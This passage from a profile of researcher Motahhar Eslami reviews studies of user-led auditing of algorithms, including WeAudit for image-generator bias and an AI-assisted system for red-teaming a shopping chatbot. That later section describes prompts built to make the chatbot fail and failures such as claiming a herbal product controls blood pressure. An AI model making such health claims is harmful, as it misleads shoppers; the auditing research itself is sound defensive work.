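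The practitioners had turned to users because their usual methods were inadequate. Software for measuring fairness produces overall scores, which don't show why a particular result offends someone. Testing within the team was also limited. One participant's team was auditing a language product although none of its developers spoke the language. Another team, whose members were white, had invented fictional users to represent Black artists, then realised they were still relying on their own imagination.

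Five practitioners wanted quotations from users because these persuaded colleagues better than graphs did. For three of the five, fairness was not officially part of the job. One team was building a model to predict who would donate to a client institution. After talking to past donors from minority backgrounds, the team realised that its data favoured rich white people and rethought the whole problem.

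Nine of the 12 practitioners had run studies with individual users, and nine had used crowdsourcing or feedback from within the product to reach more people. Reaching more people created a new difficulty, because a majority vote can hide the bias an audit is meant to find. If an image insults a group that makes up 5% of testers, the other 95% can easily outvote them. The practitioners also found it hard to recruit people with relevant experience and to guide them without passing on the team's own blind spots. Other obstacles were fears of bad publicity, privacy and legal concerns, and profit motives that worked against protecting marginalised groups.

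Deng and colleagues chose people who had tried these methods, so the interviews can't show how common the methods are. Companies that ignore their users are unlikely to appear in such a sample. Even so, the sympathetic insiders needed help to get their own colleagues to listen, which suggests that a good report from users will often not be enough.

### Attention and its limits

In a workshop for the 2022 paper, one participant wanted to send the group's report to a news agency, because developers might ignore a problem that was making them money. Li and colleagues studied how users create this kind of public pressure. They collected 17,984 tweets from audits of Twitter's image cropping, the Apple Card, Portrait AI (an app that redrew people of various races as white) and ImageNet Roulette (an art project that showed people the often offensive labels an image classifier gave their photographs).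 The researchers classified 1,800 of the tweets by hand, then trained a program to label the rest.

The researchers found five kinds of contribution. Some tweets proposed an explanation, some supplied evidence for or against one, some passed the news on, and some put it in a wider social or technical context. The fifth kind, which they called escalation, consisted of emotional reactions to what others had found. Passing the news on and reacting to it seemed especially important in getting companies and governments to respond, so a tweet that adds no evidence may still help an audit succeed.

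At least three of the four audits led to some change. But the researchers had picked prominent cases with many participants, and without quiet ones for comparison they could not show that the outrage caused the change. The neglected complaint about women's heads fits their account. The older cases fit it less well. Booking.com's users got little publicity for their discovery that the site would not let a hotel's score fall below 2.5 out of 10, yet the company later lowered the minimum to 1. Yelp's business owners got a great deal of publicity and lost in court for lack of scientific evidence. (The 2021 paper credits them with almost 700 lawsuits, but the title of the article it cites refers to nearly 700 complaints to the Federal Trade Commission, which is a different thing.)

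A company's fix may not last either. Google announced in 2020 that it had stopped its translation program from assigning jobs to men or women by stereotype, but in 2021 users found the same problem in other languages. Shen and colleagues concluded that users also need support from policy and law because the platforms have so much more power.

Publicity doesn't help people who don't know that an algorithm has harmed them. Staff at a child welfare agency see the output of a program that helps assess families, but the families usually don't. The same is true of programs that predict whether a defendant will offend again. DeVos and colleagues acknowledged that audits by users leave out many such systems. They suggested involving the people whom the decisions affect and building tools that let outsiders examine programs they would never otherwise encounter. They pointed to apps that let gig workers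 compare their wages and discover inequities that no worker could see alone. Such tools could greatly extend the method, but somebody has to know that a hidden system exists before they can build a tool to examine it, and the public still depends on researchers, journalists and regulators to learn of these systems.

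## Generative AI, public advice and her present post

By 2023 Eslami and her colleagues had seen that users notice harms that experts miss, and that companies struggle to fix the problems users report. Their next project was WeAudit, a website for both users and companies. People use it to look for harmful outputs from generative AI, which produces text or images on request. Such a system can give every user something different, so experts have no fixed set of results to check before release.

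### How WeAudit works

For *WeAudit*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025) first watched 11 people aged 18 to 80 look for harmful images in Stable Diffusion, an open-source program that draws a picture from a written description, or "prompt". Ten had never used such a program, and all 11 had trouble putting their objections into words. One compared "rich people" with "poor people" and noticed that the poor people all wore the same style of dress, but could not explain what was wrong with that. Most did not draw on their own lives until the researchers told them to, although participants in the group's 2022 study had often done so. This may be because people can recall a past search more easily than they can think of a picture they have never wanted.

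The group also interviewed seven people at technology companies who had already involved users in testing. These practitioners wanted to know what a user had seen, why it seemed harmful and to whom. Their questions became the core of the site's report form.

WeAudit users can enter two prompts side by side and compare the pictures. One of the site's examples compares "a politician giving a speech" with the same prompt for the politician's secretary, and explains how the results stereotype women. The site has 50 such examples, which the researchers took from audits by experts, and each encourages users to think of prompts that might harm them or people they care about. A sidebar keeps the user's earlier prompts and pictures, and several people noticed a problem only when they looked back through it.

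When something looks wrong, the user fills in a report. On the form, the user describes the pictures, the harm and the people it affects, and how the pictures would look without the problem. The suggested fix often helped practitioners understand the user's objection, even if they did not intend to carry it out. The user also adds tags, such as "gender" or "stereotyping social groups", and can tick a box to say that the report concerns their own identity.

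The report then appears on a forum, where others can add evidence, disagree or suggest a remedy. A chart of the most and least reported topics is meant to steer people towards neglected ones. Other people also check whether the report is clear and whether they understand why its author found the pictures harmful. The discussion may give someone an idea for a new search, and the process starts again. The NY Design Awards entry for WeAudit, which credits Eslami as a researcher, also describes a dashboard that shows AI developers and policymakers patterns across many reports.

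### Testing WeAudit

To test the site, Deng and colleagues recruited 45 students from two classes at an American university. The students audited Stable Diffusion on their own for 40 minutes, discussed it in a group for half an hour, and could then use the forum for three weeks. They wrote 164 reports. The researchers recruited 84 people through the crowdsourcing site Prolific to check the reports, and interviewed ten practitioners who evaluate generative AI at work.

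Students spent 83% of their auditing time on the comparison page, and 74% of the reports compared different prompts. One student from Pakistan thought the pictures of "Pakistani people" looked fine until they saw those of "Indian people", which were of much better quality. Looking at one set of pictures would not have revealed this difference. But a pair of prompts produces only a few images, so a report like this is a good lead to test on a larger scale, but not yet proof of a pattern.

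The examples helped people get started but made their reports somewhat less original. Students who viewed more examples sent in more reports for each prompt they tried (a correlation of 0.77), but those who viewed many often submitted close variations on what they had read. One student looked at an example about professional and unprofessional hairstyles and immediately reported on professional and unprofessional head shots. The correlation must partly reflect imitation, and keener students may have both read and written more. The chart of neglected topics did not widen the range of topics very much, although 12 students said it had nudged them. Race and gender made up 69% of the tags for affected groups.

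On average, 80% of the checkers could understand why a report's author saw harm. When they could not, it was usually because the writing was unclear. In a few cases, the whole research team understood the harm but most of the checkers did not. The researchers suspected that these authors belonged to marginalised groups with few members among the checkers. Practitioners had described the same weakness of majority votes in the 2023 interviews. The checkers only had to understand a complaint and did not test whether the program regularly behaved that way.

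On the forum, 17 students posted 62 comments on 43 of the reports. Seven of the nine most active commenters had written only one or two reports, and one of them said they enjoyed the discussion more than the auditing. Several practitioners thought comments expressing surprise would help them decide what to fix first. One explained that people would react the same way if somebody posted the problem on Twitter. Deng and colleagues were uneasy about setting priorities this way because it puts the company's reputation ahead of the people harmed.

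All ten practitioners found the reports useful, but they said so in interviews about audits unrelated to their own products or customers. The study had no comparison group that audited without WeAudit, and it did not track whether any report led to a repair. It provides good evidence that students can write reports professionals would want, but it does not show whether a company would act on them.

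### Payment for auditors

Companies that collect reports from volunteers get free testing. In the WeAudit study, students explored an average of five sets of prompts for every report they submitted, and many who submitted few reports still wrote some that practitioners singled out as valuable. "It would be unfair to compensate people only for the reports they submit," one practitioner said, but worried that some people would pretend to search if the company paid for exploration. Deng and colleagues argued that companies should pay auditors fairly, and that policymakers should encourage companies to protect auditors from disturbing material.

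The team borrowed its answer from computer security, where companies such as Google and Meta pay "bug bounties" to people who report flaws. Eslami and her co-authors had suggested a similar scheme for bias in the 2019 Yelp paper. Torres's article *Block by Block*, based on a conversation with Eslami at Carnegie Mellon's Block Center for Technology and Society, describes a plan to pay users who find prompts that reveal bias. Unlike a security bounty, it would be open to people without technical training. The team wanted to avoid relying on volunteers, as Wikipedia does, because that risks exploiting unpaid labour. They were still working out the scheme when the article appeared.

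A bounty may not remove the unfairness that the practitioner described, because it pays people only when they find something. Bias is also harder to confirm than a security flaw. A checker can test whether an attack works, but a payment for bias depends on somebody agreeing that the output is harmful. If a majority of checkers decides, the people most likely to go unpaid are members of the minorities whose reports are most needed. Another practitioner suggested bonuses for exploring topics that nobody had covered, which would at least reward some of the searching.

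### AI that assists the auditor

Even paid users cannot try everything a generative system might be asked to do. The group had kept AI assistance out of WeAudit, citing earlier research on its risks in this kind of work. By the time of the Block Center article, they were ready to try it, with people still making the critical decisions. Torres reports that the group was working with eBay on tools to improve AI-generated product descriptions, with humans guiding quality control.

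Three eBay employees are also among Eslami's co-authors on *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, September 2026), which is about another use of AI in shopping, chatbots that recommend products. Eunkyu Park, the first author, did the work while visiting Carnegie Mellon, and Eslami is listed last. Over four months and 15 meetings with industry practitioners, the team divided an audit into tasks and decided how much of each to give to AI.

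In the resulting system, one AI program suggests messages that might make the chatbot fail. It might propose asking which supplements could replace the medication that a shopper's mother can't afford. The human auditor picks, edits or ignores the suggestions, reads the chatbot's replies unaided and decides what to ask next. A second program then flags possible failures in the conversation, such as a claim that a herbal product helps control blood pressure. The auditor confirms or dismisses them, and a third program drafts a report for the auditor to edit. Sorting the finished reports is the only fully automatic step, and practitioners decide which failures matter.

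In February 2026, 71 students audited the chatbot for 12 minutes with this help and 12 minutes without it, and about half had the help first. The average share of attempts that made the chatbot fail was 4.0% without the AI and 14.2% with it. Thirty students did better with the AI, six did worse, and 35 had no success either way. Individual students also tried a wider range of approaches with the AI, although the class as a whole covered every approach and every type of failure without it.

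The students submitted 150 of the 160 reports the AI drafted without editing them, and when the AI flagged a failure, they chose the same category for it 96% of the time. One student admitted, "i didn't spend much time actually thinking about it." This casts some doubt on the higher success rate, because the students judged whether the chatbot had failed, and a program that flags nearly everything could have led them to see more failures. The AI clearly didn't persuade them every time, since it flagged 275 of the 310 attempts and they counted only 51 as successful.

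Suggestions caused fewer problems than finished text, but they still caused some. Twenty-four students said that the AI's ideas led them to approaches they might not have imagined, while six described getting stuck on its style. Park and colleagues concluded that it matters whether AI gives people material to reason with or does part of the reasoning for them. Someone who only approves a finished judgement may contribute very little, even if they formally make the final decision.

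Four practitioners who reviewed the results wanted to repeat a successful test after a repair to see whether it had worked. They also wanted to check the AI auditors themselves, for instance to see how recently they had been updated. Some feared that a company would first use AI to assist its human auditors and later to replace them. The researchers had set up the study's chatbot themselves on Google's Gemini 2.5, so the failure rates do not measure how often eBay's own products fail.

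### AI literacy and practice in companies

A bibliographic database lists at least 80 papers by Eslami up to 2025, about 20 of them from that year. They include work on radiology, how American cities buy AI, and adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a system misbehave.

A recurring subject in Eslami's work is AI literacy, the knowledge people need to understand and question AI systems. In *Exploring What People Need to Know to be AI Literate* (2025), Shixian Xie, John Zimmerman and Eslami call for tailoring that knowledge to people's different roles and responsibilities. Eslami applied the idea to young people, professionals and policymakers in *Designing AI That Matters*, a talk at the University of California, Irvine.

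According to Deng, WeAudit has also featured in 15 classes at Carnegie Mellon with more than 800 students. Four months after the WeAudit evaluation, 15 of the 17 students who answered a follow-up survey said that auditing had changed their awareness of how generative AI can do harm. (The paper also gives the number of replies as 19.) One had previously thought only of deepfakes and misinformation. About half of the respondents had since looked for bias in AI systems in their daily lives. But the researchers had written to 37 students, and those the session had made an impression on were probably more likely to reply.

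Eslami has also continued to study the people who build AI. *"I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model"* (2025), which Nadia Nahar wrote with Eslami and others, proposes using memorable stories to engage colleagues who do not already champion responsible AI ("RAI"). Another 2025 paper, on how departments of news organisations work together on AI, takes its title from a complaint that a tool might be "technically impressive" but was "practically useless to us". Eslami similarly asked in the Irvine talk what makes an AI system "impactful rather than merely impressive".

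### Public advice

Eslami has returned to the subject of her doctorate in advising policymakers. She and 15 co-authors wrote *Better Feeds*, a Knight-Georgetown Institute report on how to design and govern online algorithms so that they put users first. In its summary, the institute recommends detailed transparency about an algorithm's design, attention to users' choices and default settings, and assessments of long-term impact.

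The advice on transparency and defaults fits her Facebook study, in which some people began using the feed's settings only after learning that the feed was filtered. People who never open the settings get the defaults the company chose. The report is a joint work, so its recommendations are not hers alone, though she endorsed them.

On 15 November 2023 she spoke at a webinar on young people and AI, and Children and Screens has published an extract. Her team had shown children online search results and asked whether they were fair. In pictures of weddings, the children noticed that the couples were young, that people were marrying within their own race and that none of the couples were gay or lesbian. Eslami said that children are "really better than maybe we think they are" at this. When they saw results for "computer programmer", children pointed out that more programmers are men, and discussed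 whether a search should reflect that or "inspire an ideal world".

The researchers had deliberately picked skewed results, and asking a child whether something is fair hints that it may not be. The sessions are therefore better evidence of what children can notice when an adult asks than of what they notice on their own. Eslami has also studied the opposite risk, co-writing a preprint called *Children's Overtrust and Shifting Perspectives of Generative AI* the following year.

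Eslami stated her position on who should oversee AI most clearly in the Irvine talk, where she argued that democratic accountability can work on a large scale "when power and responsibility are shared" and users and communities can identify failures and act on them. Her biography for the event describes her aim as responsible AI built "with and by" users instead of on their behalf.

### Present post, honours and funders

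WeAudit won a best paper award in October 2025 at CSCW, a leading conference on how people use computers to work together. Deng also lists a 2024 best paper award from HCOMP, a conference on crowdsourcing, for a paper with Eslami on what influences users' detection of harmful bias. The paper on stories for sceptical colleagues won another at CHI in 2026. According to her biographies, Eslami is also one of the "100 Brilliant Women in AI Ethics", though they don't give the year.

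Since her Google PhD Fellowship, she has received two more awards from the company, the Google Research Scholar Award and the Google Academic Research Award for Society-Centered AI. In February 2024 she, Deng, Holstein and Hong received a Microsoft AI & Society Fellowship to study how to regulate AI in light of what companies do in practice. The Block Center gave $65,000 to the project on auditing generative AI in January 2025. Eslami lists the US National Science Foundation, Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Cisco and IBM as funders.

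Several of these companies make the kinds of systems whose accountability she studies, so their grants raise a milder form of the conflict of interest that the 2014 paper described for researchers inside a company. She has published criticism of Google's products while taking its money, but a publication list doesn't show which studies a researcher chose not to start.

Eslami gave Carnegie Mellon as her affiliation on the September 2026 paper, while Holstein gave EPFL in Lausanne and Deng gave Microsoft Research. Her biographies describe her as an assistant professor in the Human-Computer Interaction Institute and the Software and Societal Systems Department, but they are undated, so her rank may have changed.
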